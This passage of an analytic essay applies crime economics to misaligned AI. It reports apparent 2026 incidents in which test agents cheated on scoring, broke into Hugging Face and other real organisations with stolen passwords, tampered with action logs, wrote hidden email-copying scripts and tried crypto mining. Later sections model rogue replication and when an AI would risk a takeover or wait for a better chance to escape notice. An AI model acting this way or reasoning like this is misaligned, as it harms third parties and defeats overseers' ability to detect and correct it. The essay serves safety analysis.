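The difference can grow over time, because a thief who steals $100,000 can pay for another 33,000 searches, while a researcher who reports the same flaw gets $10,000, enough for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou concluded that closing the difference would require bounties close to the full value of the flaw, or searches that are ten times cheaper for defenders than for attackers.

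The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty, however, and the model leaves out the contract's owner, who has the most to lose. If thieves would otherwise find every flaw, an owner who finds a flaw first saves the contract's full value. The owner can also search before putting the contract on the blockchain, when there are no rivals. If one contract in 1,000 is flawed and each search costs $3, searching is worthwhile for any contract that will hold more than $3,000, half the thief's break-even value. Gervais and Zhou suggested giving the tool to owners but didn't include this in their calculation. The model also omits the cost of laundering, which would raise the thief's break-even value.

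An owner who waits loses much of this advantage. Gervais and Zhou studied 19 past thefts in which they could date the flaw's first appearance. If the search had started as soon as the flaw appeared, their best model would have found it before the thief used it in about 47% of cases. Starting a week later would have reduced that to 21%. Some owners also can't be reached. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other.

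### Finding a flaw and fixing it

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should attack their own systems with AI agents that they build. AI companies' safeguards don't stop a criminal who runs an openly available model on his own computers, because he can remove them, so Zhuo and colleagues think defenders have to find the flaws before criminals do. They would keep the attacking agents in closed test environments and use what they learn to train other agents that can only defend.

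This works only if somebody can then fix what the agents find. That can be harder than stealing, because an exploit has to work only once and a patch must stop the theft without disrupting other users. Huang and colleagues tested patching on contracts whose owners could still change them. GPT-5.5's patches blocked the original attack in 48% of cases, but only 23% both blocked it and kept the contract working properly for honest users. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 99% of the attacks, but all but 1% of them broke something that users needed.

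Huang and colleagues could run this test on only 94 of their 541 cases. In nearly three quarters of them, the owner could not replace the contract's code once it was on the blockchain. For those contracts, a search after launch mostly helps thieves, unless the owner can move the money elsewhere in time. Owners of ordinary software have an easier task because they can send out an update.

Even a defender with good AI tools may not keep up completely. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), a theoretical model of an AI arms race, the attacker uses AI both to strengthen his attacks and to get round the defender's AI. Let *q₀* be the chance of a break-in before either side uses AI, *h* the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and *e* the protection that the defender's AI adds. The chance of a break-in is then:

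*q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + e))*

Suppose *q₀* is 10%. If only the defender uses AI, with *e* equal to 4, the chance falls to about 2%. If the attacker also uses AI, which doubles *h* from 1 to 2 and halves *e*, the chance rises to about 7%. That is still lower than before AI, and much lower than the 18% the defender would face if only the attacker used AI. These values are invented, and with others the attacker could be better off than before AI.

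Bono expects that defenders who attack their own systems will reduce the attacker's advantage but not remove it, because an attacker can change methods at once, while a company has to make sure a fix won't interrupt its business. In the model, defenders benefit most when what they learn from an attack on one part of a network improves detection in the others. If the information spreads perfectly, having more parts to protect no longer makes the defence weaker. Bono also thinks companies spend too much on defences that send attackers to somebody else, and too little on warning each other. This is the displacement that criminologists worry about, but he makes this argument outside the formal model and has no data to test it.

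### Organisations that are slow to update

Many organisations don't install available security updates. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone think such neglect was often a reasonable risk, since there weren't enough skilled criminals to attack everyone. They expect this to change because AI will let people attack without much skill or supervision, and will remove clues that help the police identify them, such as reused code and working hours.

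AI also makes it riskier to delay installing a security update. Once a software company publishes an update, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Cheng and colleagues tested how well models can turn known flaws into exploits. One test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and Mythos Preview managed to run its own code there with 21 of them. Another test used 898 flaws in widely used software, with some of the software's usual protections off. Given two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited the intended one 157 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, did so 15 times. All these flaws already had fixes, so the results matter most to people who install them late.

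A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had written that language models weren't yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, and they expected the danger to be in programs with few users. If models can also exploit popular programs cheaply, an attacker no longer has to choose between a difficult target with many users and an easy one with few.

Better tools won't help a company protect software it doesn't know it has. In March 2017, the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and fixed it within days, except in one old application that everybody had overlooked. Intruders got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million people. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic updates and a proper inventory, but Equifax hadn't acted on the recommendations.

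Murphy and Stone predict a surge in attacks on companies like this, but they support the prediction with arguments rather than measurements. Cheaper break-ins don't make victims more willing to pay, and the share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen substantially. Attacks will become profitable only where the cost of breaking in was the main obstacle.

Suppose a gang has a 10% chance of breaking into a small company and, if it gets in, a 20% chance of being paid a $5,000 ransom. After a launderer takes a fifth, the gang's average revenue is $80 per attack. If each attack takes $500 of a skilled hacker's time, the gang has no reason to try it. If AI can do the same work for $20, the gang makes an average profit of $60 and has a reason to attack every such company it can find. But if a company installs updates promptly and cuts the gang's chance of getting in to 2%, the average revenue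 falls to $16, and the attack loses money even at $20.

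## Which costs would bind a misaligned AI?

A gang that uses AI to break into companies has to pay for the AI out of its ransoms. A misaligned AI might not have this expense. If it ran on its developer's computers, the developer would already be paying for the chips and electricity. If it had escaped to computers its developer doesn't control, it would have to rent or steal them.

Suppose an attack takes ten copies of an AI agent a week, each copy costs $50 a day to run, and the target would yield $2,000. The attack would cost $3,500, so a gang would leave the target alone, and so would an escaped AI that needed the money. An AI on its developer's computers could attack anyway, because the developer would be paying, but the developer could also switch it off. Escaping would prevent that, but the AI would then have to earn the money to run itself.

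### An attack that made no money

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

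Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They had an AI model classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as looking for information about the program that would score their tests, or for access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Sixty-six mentioned getting shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The reported goals did not include money. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, but they also concluded from the agents' messages that the main aim was to understand the scoring.

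The attack was worthless as an investment. The agents had already worked out the secret codes that the test asked for, but they assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them, so they broke into a company to get round that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes. A thief who made such mistakes would eventually run out of money, but OpenAI was paying for the agents' mistakes.

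The agents did weigh gains against losses, but they measured them in test results and in the computing budget left for their runs. One had planned an experiment on the scorer but dropped it minutes before finishing, because it put the risk of spoiling its own result at perhaps over 20% and the benefit at under 5%. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, usually because they had little budget left or expected to fail anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then went ahead, reasoning that its run might already be worth almost nothing. Herley's comparison of gain and cost still describes these choices, but banks and police can't affect either the gain or the cost.

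Some of the behaviour may have been closer to habit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training had inadvertently reinforced behaviour that contributed to the attack. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. An AI with such a habit might attack even when it had nothing to gain.

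The attack had mostly ended before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and began containing it the next day, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

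### A phone number that one model could not buy

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access and that their environment was simulated, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

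In one of these runs, a small expense held up an attack by Claude Mythos 5. The model needed an account on a public software site, which required an email address, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. A number would have cost a criminal very little, but the model couldn't find a free one, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number. The harmful code it published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

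The agents that attacked Hugging Face had similar trouble. OpenAI saw no sign that any of them managed to open an account there, and some requests failed because Hugging Face recognised the senders as bots. They got in with passwords that other people had left exposed on the internet.

In Anthropic's third case, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one. A human attacker would want to know how many of those 9,000 were worth the effort, but the model had no reason to estimate this because it lost almost nothing each time it failed. It stopped when it concluded that the organisation it had broken into was real. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs but continued.

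ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January, which its search had missed because it relied on AI to read the records. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them, though in some cases the agents did little more than leave messages on public websites. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

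### Why this was not a plan to seize power

An AI that wanted power would presumably try to keep any access it gained. The agents inside Hugging Face instead lost interest when they found little about the scorer. One of the main organisers on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and seems to have turned away from the attack once other agents reported no connection. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents tried to earn money or set up lasting copies of themselves. Anthropic also saw no evidence in its incidents of a model pursuing its own goal, and considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the set-up mistake supports it.

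This is reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about their methods. To pass a test, they collected passwords, took over other people's computers and looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. An AI with a more dangerous aim would need many of the same methods. Wijk and colleagues also weren't asked to find out whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had taken part in the attack and tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably.

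A more recent case is harder to explain as an attempt to pass a test. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects this behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions, but isn't sure.

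### Paying, avoiding or passing on each cost

An AI attacker faces the same list of costs as a human one, but who pays them depends on where the AI runs:

| Cost | On its developer's computers | After an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | The developer pays for every copy | The AI pays for every copy |
| Skill | The developer has paid for the training | The AI keeps its skill if it can afford to run the full model |
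| Computing power | Free to the AI, up to limits the developer sets | The AI must rent it or steal it |
| Money | Needed only for things outside, such as a phone number | Needed all the time, and the AI must launder it if it is stolen |
| Accounts and identities | Checks get in the way, but stolen passwords can get round them | Needed to rent computers and receive money |
| Time | The developer can end a run at any moment | The rent falls due whether or not an attack has worked |
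| Getting caught | Shutdown or retraining | Loss of servers, accounts and funds |

A misaligned AI's costs would differ most from a human criminal's in labour. At $50 an hour, 700 people would cost $280,000 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI accidentally paid for 700 agents during a test. One agent doesn't necessarily do the work of one person, but no criminal gang could put hundreds of skilled people onto a new target within a few hours.

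Identity checks can't stop an AI that persuades people to help it. Hindustan Times reports that in August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were inclined to use social engineering (deceiving people to get what they need). AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A scammer who recruits a money mule also persuades someone to help, and in both cases the helper may be held responsible.

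Time limits an AI less than it limits a person. Boredom drove some booter operators out of business, and most thieves give up on a target that yields nothing. In October 2026 researchers at Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents never to stop trying to get the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist. The agents started probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the maths test involved, and later sent 36,411 requests in three hours to a decoy that Epoch had set up, according to the Russian blog andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer. The agents carried on because the researchers had told them to, even though the density of viable targets, in Herley's terms, was zero.

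Prison deters people from committing crimes and stops those who have committed them from committing more. Shutting down an AI also stops it from doing more harm, but the threat of shutdown may not deter it. The agents that volunteered for risky experiments thought the experiments were worth the end of their own runs. An AI that needed to keep running to carry out its plans might be more cautious, but it might also try harder to hide. A developer therefore can't count on the threat of shutdown and has to notice the attack in time, which also costs money. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI gave them free, to analyse a few days of the agents' activity.

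### An escaped AI has to pay the rent

In 2024 METR described how an AI might support itself outside its developer's control, and called this rogue replication. The AI would first need a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would run them on computers its developer couldn't reach and earn money, for instance by defrauding businesses over email. It would then spend the money on more computers to run more copies.

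Here the profit condition returns, along with the difficulty of turning stolen access into cash. As with a hacker's proceeds, the authorities may freeze a share *s*, and the launderer takes a fee *f* on the rest. A copy that steals *y* a day and costs *r* a day to run supports itself if:

*y × (1 − s) × (1 − f) > r*

Suppose a copy of the AI costs $100 a day to run, the authorities freeze 20% of what it steals, and the launderer charges 30% of the rest. A copy that steals $150 a day keeps $84, which doesn't cover its running cost. A copy that steals $200 a day keeps $112, a surplus of $12. If starting another copy costs $3,000, saving that much would take 250 days. A copy that steals $400 a day has a surplus of $124 and could save the same amount in about 24 days. Doubling the theft from $200 to $400 a day therefore makes the population grow about ten times as fast, as long as there are enough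 victims.

The money available from crime limits how many copies of itself an escaped AI could pay to run. If it took 1% of the $20.9 billion in losses that the FBI counted for 2025, it would have about $117 million left after the same freezes and fees. That would run about 3,200 copies for a year at $100 a day each, or 32,000 at $10 a day. Both daily costs are invented to give a sense of scale. For comparison, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for one test, though only for days.

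An escaped AI would have one advantage over a gang, because it could live on crimes that pay too little to interest people. It would only have to cover its running costs, whereas a gang's members will leave if they can earn more in other jobs. However, human criminals could use similar models, and they would compete for the same victims. The AI would also need money mules or launderers, and if it had too few of them, running more copies of itself would increase the rent it pays for computers but add very little income.

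It could instead try to steal computing power. Hijacked home computers used to sell for a few cents each, but the most capable models need expensive servers with many specialised chips, and an owner would probably notice somebody else using them. It could also mine cryptocurrency on other people's chips, which earns money without a victim having to send any. Hindustan Times reports that researchers working with ROME, an agent developed by Alibaba, saw it attempt this without authorisation in December 2025. Of the incidents described here, this comes closest to an AI raising funds, but it doesn't show what the money was for, or that the agent had any use for it.

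### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute has measured some of the skills an AI would need for rogue replication. Its RepliBench tests include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

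The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the early stages of the process. They did worse at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. Given the cash-out problem, one would expect roughly the reverse, but the tests were simplified, and no real bank was trying to get its money back.

An AI would also have to complete the stages in sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retrying could improve its odds, but a failed attempt that exposed it would lower them. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen none try to replicate unprompted. Those results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. In a more recent case, Mythos 5 could break into a security company's systems but failed to raise enough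 money to buy a phone number.

### Are the brakes missing or only different?

On one reading of the 2026 incidents, an AI attacker lacks the constraints that limit human crime. It earns no wages, can't go to prison and may have nothing to sell. It resembles a state's hackers, who work from a budget rather than from profits, except that the AI's developer never agreed to fund the attack. Bank controls that make stolen money hard to move would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents weren't after money.

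On the other reading, the AI no longer has those limits, but it depends on its developer in a way that no burglar depends on the police. An AI on its developer's computers can act only while the developer keeps it running, and the developer can record what it does. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and responded with stricter isolation, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It also deactivated the internal model that had carried out most of the attack.

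These measures work only if somebody notices the breach in time, and in July OpenAI took eight days from its start to notice. The measures also depend on accurate records. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than their human overseers, but the overseers would have to rely on the same records.

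An AI could avoid both paying for computing power and being switched off by secretly taking over some of its developer's own computers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that this had partly happened, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's infrastructure. A METR study of four AI companies, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, concluded that models already had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" inside those companies. A minimal deployment of a few hidden copies is much easier to remove than a large operation, and a developer that finds the copies can still cut off their computing power.

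For now, the second reading seems closer to the truth, although the limits took effect late and perhaps partly by luck. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen passwords and shut the agents out. But switching off an AI helps much less if it has already done something irreversible.

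## Does aiming at one decisive success remove the constraint?

A decisive success is one after which nobody can stop or correct the attacker, for example by shutting down a misaligned AI. An AI that valued such a success highly enough might seem free of the economic limits on thieves, because that one success would make up for almost any number of failures.

Herley's condition for attacking everyone covers an attacker like this. If a failure costs $100 and a success is worth $1 billion, attacking everyone is worthwhile as long as one target in ten million is viable. If the prize is infinite or failures cost nothing, the attacker has a reason to try everyone, as in the textbook model. But Herley also assumed that the attacker with an infinite prize had infinite resources. An attacker with a limited budget can still run out of money before the first success.

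The claim that a misaligned AI fits this case assumes that it doesn't have to sell what it takes, values one success above many losses, and can keep trying after many failures. An attacker can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. North Korea's hackers, for example, can keep trying after many failures but still have to launder what they steal.

### From access to control

Like a spy, an AI that steals passwords or computing power for its own use doesn't have to sell what it takes, so it needs neither a buyer nor a money mule. But an AI that wants a decisive success still has to turn its access into power that people can't take back, whereas a spy may be finished once he has copied a file.

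Turning a break-in into lasting control is much like cashing out, because the victim can intervene first. A bank can reverse a transfer, and a company can cancel stolen passwords, disconnect machines and restore its files. An AI would have to keep preventing recoveries like the one after Ukraine's 2015 blackout.

### When is a small chance worth taking?

A thief whose attack fails loses what he spent on it, while an AI may also lose its position, because its developer may shut it down or retrain it.

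In this invented example, a decisive success is worth *V* = 100 to an AI. Its present position, in which people let it run and it achieves some of what it wants, is worth *S* = 20. An attempt costs *C* = 1 and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the AI loses *S*. Doing nothing leaves the AI with *S*, while trying gives it *pV − C* on average, so it acts only if:

*p > (S + C) / V*

| Situation | S | C | V | Chance of success needed |
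|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure position | 20 | 1 | 100 | 21% |
| Secure position, free computing | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| Developer about to replace the AI | 2 | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| Secure position, prize ten times larger | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.1% |

Free computing makes almost no difference here, because most of what the AI risks is its position. An AI whose developer is about to replace it has little to lose, so a 3% chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. A larger prize also lowers the chance of success the AI needs. But the formula shows only when an AI would want to try, and an attempt with a 3% chance of success fails 97% of the time.

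The threshold also depends on whether anyone notices a failure. If the AI in the secure position lost *S* after only half of its failures, the chance of success it needs would fall from 21% to about 12%. Better monitoring can therefore discourage an attempt even if it doesn't make success less likely.

### Waiting for a better chance

A 30% chance of success is above the 21% threshold, but an AI with that chance may do better by waiting. Suppose its chance of success would rise to 60% in a year, and there is a 70% chance that it could still act then. Waiting gives it an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, compared with 30% if it acts now. Acting now would be better only if the chance that it could still act in a year were below 50%.

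A larger prize doesn't make this AI less patient, because a 42% chance of success is better than a 30% chance whether success is worth 100 or a million. An attacker that cares greatly about a single success may therefore behave very differently from the attacker in Herley's infinite-gain case, who attacks everyone. It may leave many promising targets alone to avoid giving itself away, and a long period without attacks would then be poor evidence that the AI is safe.

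Plans to improve security can also prompt the AI to act sooner. If the improvements would reduce its later chance of success to 40%, waiting would give it a 28% chance overall, so it would do better to act now, with a 30% chance. Defenders would still benefit, because the AI's overall chance would fall from 42% to 30%, but they would need to be ready for an attempt before the improvements were finished.

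### Giving an AI something to lose

One way to discourage an attempt is to make the AI's present position more valuable. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose doing this by law. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to switch off even a partly misaligned one. For example, an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its developer's is worth much less to the developer than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. An AI that expects to be switched off has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to switch it off.

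Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and a misaligned AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by disabling it, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would add little, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would work. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would take from people whatever it gave the AI. They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might provide a cure for a disease in return for computing power. No court could enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But they expect billions of small trades to make peace worth more to both sides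 than victory. An AI that owned property would also have something a court could take away.

In the example above, if trade raised *S* from 2 to 40, the AI would need a 41% chance of success instead of 3%. But an AI with money could also rent computers and hire people, which might improve its chances. If its chances rose from 2% to 45%, the new rights would have made an attempt worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein consider whether AIs would use their rights to gain power, and think this is less likely than it might seem.

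The proposal depends on people having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could even if AIs did every job better, because an AI might still pay people to do less valuable work and spend its own time on something more valuable. The proposal also depends on how much more the AI could gain by taking over. If *V* were 10,000, an *S* of 40 would raise the threshold to only 0.41%.

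### A contest in which one win is enough

Economists have tested how people behave when an attacker needs only one win. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018), 96 students played a game with four targets. The defender received 200 francs, the game's currency, for holding all four. The attacker received a prize for winning at least one, which was 40 francs in some rounds and 80 in others. Both sides divided tokens among the targets without seeing the other's choice, and lost every token they used.

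The researchers tried two rules. Under the lottery rule, each side's chance of winning a target equalled its share of the tokens there. The first few tokens on a target help most, so in theory the attacker should spread his tokens equally over all four. Under the auction rule, the side with more tokens on a target won it. Putting only a few tokens on a target is then usually a waste, so in theory the attacker should attack at most one target, chosen at random.

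| Rule and attacker's prize | Targets attacked, in theory | How often students attacked one or none | Attacker's average tokens per target | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | Four | 54% | 4.4 | 51% |
| Lottery, 80 | Four | 51% | 7.8 | 68% |
| Auction, 40 | One or none | 89% | 4.4 | 33% |
| Auction, 80 | One | 81% | 7.7 | 68% |

Students often concentrated on one target even when spreading their tokens was the better strategy in theory. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that this felt natural because one win was enough. Concentrating may have cost the students money. When the prize was smaller and the heaviest spenders were excluded, attacks on one target earned an average of 3.83 francs under the lottery rule, compared with 6.66 for attacks on all four. With everyone included, the disadvantage nearly disappeared, with averages of 2.84 and 3.13 francs.

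Doubling the prize led attackers to spend about three quarters more and win more often. But needing only one win didn't guarantee a profit. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, predicts that under the auction rule an attacker with the smaller prize will make no profit on average and won't attack at all in a fifth of the rounds.

In the same theory, under the auction rule, an attacker with a prize above 50 francs has no reason to spend more if the prize rises further. Instead, the defender gives up more often. With an attacker's prize of 80, the defender should leave every target undefended 37.5% of the time (the students did so 30% of the time). With a prize of 800, the formula gives about 94%. The rate rises because the defender's prize stays at 200. If the defender's prize also rose tenfold, the rate would stay at 37.5%.

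People would also have everything to lose in a takeover, so an AI's enormous prize wouldn't by itself make them give up defending. But the companies and governments that pay for defences might count only their own share of the loss and so spend too little. The experiment also leaves out the AI's main risk, which is that a failed takeover might be its last attempt. Students who lost some tokens could attack again in the next round.

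### Can the AI afford to fail?

An attacker who can keep making independent attempts will eventually get in. Whether an AI can keep trying depends on what its failures reveal. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and each failure gives defenders a chance *q* of stopping the AI for good. Its chance of ever succeeding is:

*p / (p + q(1 − p))*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%) and defenders never notice the failures, an AI that keeps trying is bound to succeed eventually. If each failure has a 1% chance of getting the AI stopped, its overall chance of success is about 50%, and if that risk is 20%, its chance is less than 5%. The AI can therefore keep trying through many failures only if almost all of them go unnoticed, even if it pays nothing for computing.

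A failure that people notice can also hurt other AIs' chances. The attack on Hugging Face wasn't an attempt to take over, and the damage disclosed so far was limited. Even so, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that people would come to see it as an inflection point. In the same month, more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers from AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes two proposals in Congress. One would require developers to report critical incidents and undergo audits, and the other would require them to be able to turn their AIs off quickly. The blog says it may be too soon to credit the attack for these proposals.

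A patient AI would therefore have a reason not to wait too long, because a less patient one might alert everybody first. But a warning helps only if people can respond in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes 2025 exercises in which participants had to deal with a loss of control at an AI company. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

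People may also dismiss a failure because it seems harmless. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking the replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and started receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

### Should people rely on the AI failing?

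The donotreply.com story appears in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its co-founders. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that designers should avoid depending on assumptions, even ones that look safe.

He also gives an example of why rare weaknesses may not be safe. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Someone who tried a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. In Herley's terms, the density of viable targets is practically zero, but this protects the program only from attackers who can't work out where to look.

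Yudkowsky concludes that developers should build an AI that doesn't search for ways to harm them, and should never run one that does and hope it finds none. He also thinks an AI that discovers a new ability should wait for permission to use it, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator reacting in time. The July breach supports this, because OpenAI took eight days to notice it. But nobody yet knows how to make sure that a capable AI never looks for ways around its limits. Until somebody does, developers have to rely partly on making such attempts fail.

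The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more trust in defences outside the AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure protect people from both misaligned AI and human attackers. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning further research might show that the risk is zero. They also expect misaligned systems to fail while little is at stake. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

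An AI that was waiting for a better chance would pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI might deceive its developers, but consider this an engineering problem, since developers can examine the AI's internals and use other AIs to detect deception. The 2026 incidents give this view some support, because the agents misbehaved during tests, before anyone had trusted them with power. But the incidents don't rule out an AI that is waiting, because such an AI wouldn't have caused an incident.

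The two sides also disagree about how to combine defences. Narayanan and Kapoor favour many layers, while Yudkowsky wants one defence that should hold on its own, with others behind it. He compares a series of weak defences to twenty amateur codes applied one after another, which an intern at the National Security Agency would break in an afternoon. The comparison fits defences that share a weakness, but it fits less well for defences as different as a bank's identity check and a power company's manual controls, because a trick that gets past the first won't usually help with the second.

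### One act or a long chain?

Layered defences help most if a takeover requires many steps. An AI might have to escape, pay for its own computers, avoid discovery, and stop people from recovering. If five independent steps all had to succeed, each would need about a 73% chance of success to give the AI the 21% overall chance it needs in the example. With ten steps, each would need about 86%. An AI whose developer was about to replace it would need only about 50% at each of five steps.

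In July the agents completed only part of such a chain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems.

Some single acts, such as releasing a dangerous virus, could do enormous and irreversible harm, but even these take preparation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack requires materials, special equipment and practical skill, and that defenders can make each of these harder to get. They are writing about people who misuse AI, but an AI would need the same things. Irreversible harm also isn't always a decisive success. An AI that published its own weights couldn't take them back, but people could still fight the copies.

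A long chain of steps protects people less if the AI can complete it quickly or retry the ones it fails. Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that new technology spreads slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, but they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. They expect a difficult transition in cybersecurity, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the broader claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

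### Are an AI's goals unbounded?

The infinite-gain case requires a goal that no limited success can satisfy. The best-known example is an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. That limited goal gave them no reason to risk everything for control of the world, though it didn't make them harmless.

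Future AIs may have larger goals. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to build AIs that carry out long-term plans, because such AIs would be useful for much of the work people do. Narayanan and Kapoor think training an AI to maximise a single score over a long period is especially likely to go wrong. In one case, a boat-racing program circled the same area to collect points and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents designed this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

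Even an AI that always wanted more could get only what the world contains, so its gain from a takeover would be finite. Whether it would attempt one depends on how that gain compares with what it could get without a takeover. If it could already get 80% as much, it would need a chance of success above 80% to risk losing that, but if it could get only a billionth as much, a tiny chance would be enough.

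If the prize were infinite, any plan with any chance of success would have an infinite expected value, so the calculation could not rank a careful attempt above a careless one. The AI would need another way to choose, and the obvious one is to prefer the plan most likely to succeed. It would then care very little about cost, but it would still have a reason to delay an attempt that would probably fail.
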